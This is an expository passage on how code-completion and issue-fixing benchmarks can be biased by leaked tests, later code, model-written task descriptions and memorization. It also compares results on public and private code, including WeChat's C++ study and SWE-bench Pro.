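Suppose the billing project has a test that creates an order with a subtotal of 100 and a tax rate of 20%, and expects `totalFor` to return 120. A search that finds this test gives the model a worked example of the method it has to write. RepoScope's published code left such tests in the searchable project. When *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* repeated the comparison without them, RepoScope still beat every other method the paper compared with DyCoder. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, it solved 43.0% of CoderEval's Python functions, against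 24.4% for the model alone. Much of its gain therefore doesn't depend on finding those tests.

Code that developers wrote after the function is harder to hide than its tests. *HumanEvo* (2024) restores the whole project to its state just before the developer added the function. PolyCodeEval lists it as having 400 functions in two languages. Rolling back removes later callers, but it also restores helpers that the team has since changed or deleted. A benchmark that uses a project's latest version can therefore make retrieval look worse as well as better.

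The task descriptions can also leak information about the finished code. In PolyCodeEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them from the developers' code. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored the descriptions, and Yang and colleagues then tested the same three models on the tasks, so the final wording may suit those models unusually well. A description written from the finished `totalFor` might mention "the tax rules for the order's region", which contains both words of the name `TaxRules`. A developer who hasn't found the helper might just write "include tax". Better descriptions also help direct generation, but they probably help a search more, because they share words with the code it has to find.

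An agent can also find the answer in a project's stored history, which normally includes the fix it is supposed to write. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* therefore deletes everything after the date of the problem report and cuts off network access. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 model-written fixes that had passed all their tests in earlier SWE-bench experiments. For some of them, the prompt had included the solution, either in the problem report or in the comments under it. Others were wrong but had passed because the tests were weak. In one of these, for the plotting library Matplotlib, the model changed `cbook.py`, while the developers had changed `_axes.py`.

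### Code completion at WeChat

Companies rarely let outsiders test models on their code, so most of the evidence comes from their own staff. Yang, Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, used the C++ code behind the messaging service WeChat for *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (2025). Three senior developers spent three weeks choosing 100 functions from production systems and annotating them with context and comments. The researchers searched 1,669 internal projects for code to add to the prompt, and tested 26 open models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion weights.

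The study compared two kinds of retrieval. In the first, a language model reads the unfinished code and lists the names to look up, and the prompt then includes their definitions. In the second, the prompt includes the four most similar functions, found with BM25, embeddings, or both. The study scored answers with *CodeBLEU*, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an answer matches the developer's code in its tokens, structure and data flow.

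| Model | No retrieval | Function definitions | Similar code, BM25 | Similar code, embeddings | Similar code, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.2 | 42.2 | 55.1 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 38.1 | 42.2 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.1 | 40.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 33.0 | 34.0 | 45.2 | 49.0 | 55.6 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 22.5 | 11.6 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 13.7 |

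Retrieving similar code raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 28 points, and retrieving definitions raised it by 7. Definitions may have helped less because an unfinished `totalFor` doesn't mention `rateFor`, so there is no name to look up. CodeLlama 70B did worse with every kind of retrieval than with none.

These gains are hard to compare with those on public code because the researchers ran no tests. CodeBLEU scores an answer by its similarity to the developer's code, so copying the house style from a similar function raises the score even if the answer is wrong. Gu and colleagues did run the code, and they found that adding similar code made models fail more often.

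The 100 functions might also have been in the code that the system searched, which would make the task trivial. That seems unlikely, because DeepSeek-V3's score rose only from 55.1 to 63.6 when the researchers used the complete function as the query. If the functions had been there, BM25 would have returned the function itself, and a strong model could have copied it.

Three other WeChat developers rated answers that three of the models gave for 52 of the functions. Every prompt included retrieved similar code. The developers attributed about 52% of the errors to missing or wrong logic. The form's other two categories were missing outside dependencies and calls to functions that don't exist, so those probably make up most of the rest. Even with retrieval, close to half of the errors seem to have involved code outside the function.

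### How private code differs

WeChat's code has features that most benchmarks lack. C++ header files include other header files, sometimes through several layers, so a definition can be far from the code that uses it. Programs generate some of the code from short message definitions, and the researchers removed this output because it would have filled the search results with boilerplate. Some helpers are *macros*, pieces of text that the compiler expands before it reads the code, and the researchers had to convert them into functions to make them searchable. The code spans 1,669 projects, so the helper a developer needs may be in a different project from the one they have open.

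In-house frameworks affect the calls themselves more than any of these. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025), another study of WeChat code, reports that the company's specialised code differs greatly from the open-source code that models train on, and that privacy concerns keep the company from using commercial completion services even when they are better. A company in that position has to use models it can run itself, so results for GPT-5.4 or Claude don't apply to it.

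Private code may also have weaker documentation, but the WeChat test can't show how much that matters, since its developers supplied the comments.

### The private part of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, comes closest to a comparison of public and private code that judges solutions by running tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks, of which 731 public and 858 held-out tasks come from open-source projects and 276 commercial tasks come from startups' private code. There are 18 private codebases, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page. The public projects have licences that require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the source. Scale expects this to discourage model makers from training on them, but the code is still on the internet.

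The table compares the public and private scores of five models. Scale published both scores for the first two models and the public scores for the other three. The private scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from Wombatech, which mirrors a June 2026 summary of Scale's results. The private score for Muse Spark 1.1 comes from the coding-tool vendor Morph, as of October 2026.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Relative drop |
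|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 16% |

Every model did worse on the private code. With 276 private tasks, chance alone can move a score by about six points either way, so Opus 4.6's drop could be noise, but Muse Spark 1.1's probably isn't. According to Morph, the newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had no entry on either board in October.

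The drop can't all be attributed to memorization, because the private tasks come from different projects and may be harder. Scale also changed its test set-up over time, limiting some models to 50 steps and others to 250. This difference might explain why Opus 4.5 lost half its score and its successor lost a tenth.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken, for example because the tests require details that the description leaves out. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The audit covered only the public tasks, so nobody outside Scale knows whether the private ones are better or worse.

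### The likely size of the bias

No published experiment has had models write the same kind of method in public and private code, with and without access to the helpers it calls, and then run tests on the results. The conclusions below are inferences from the studies above, most of which tested agents that fix reported problems.

A model that sees no project code should do worse on private methods than on the public benchmarks. Renaming reduced the three models' successes by 8% to 17%. Four of the five models succeeded 9% to 35% less often on SWE-bench Pro's private tasks than on its public ones, but part of that drop is probably because the private tasks are harder. Memory may matter less on projects less famous than Django, which would include many of those in DevEval and PolyCodeEval. In the Huawei tests, small models also did worse on private code, getting 85% of the company's internal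 calls wrong, compared with about 70% of those in public projects.

Even with good context, models should do worse on private code, because they can't recall it from training and the search no longer finds any leaked tests, later code or well-worded descriptions that helped on public projects. A drop of a tenth to a third from the public scores seems a reasonable guess for a strong model, with a larger drop for a company that can only use small open models.

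It is less certain whether tests on public projects understate or overstate the gain from context. A model that remembers a project's code scores higher without context, which hides part of the gain. If the context leaks the answer, the score with context rises too, and the gain looks larger than it is. For calls to in-house helpers, memory probably has the larger effect, because a model that has never seen `TaxRules` can't name it unless the context shows it.
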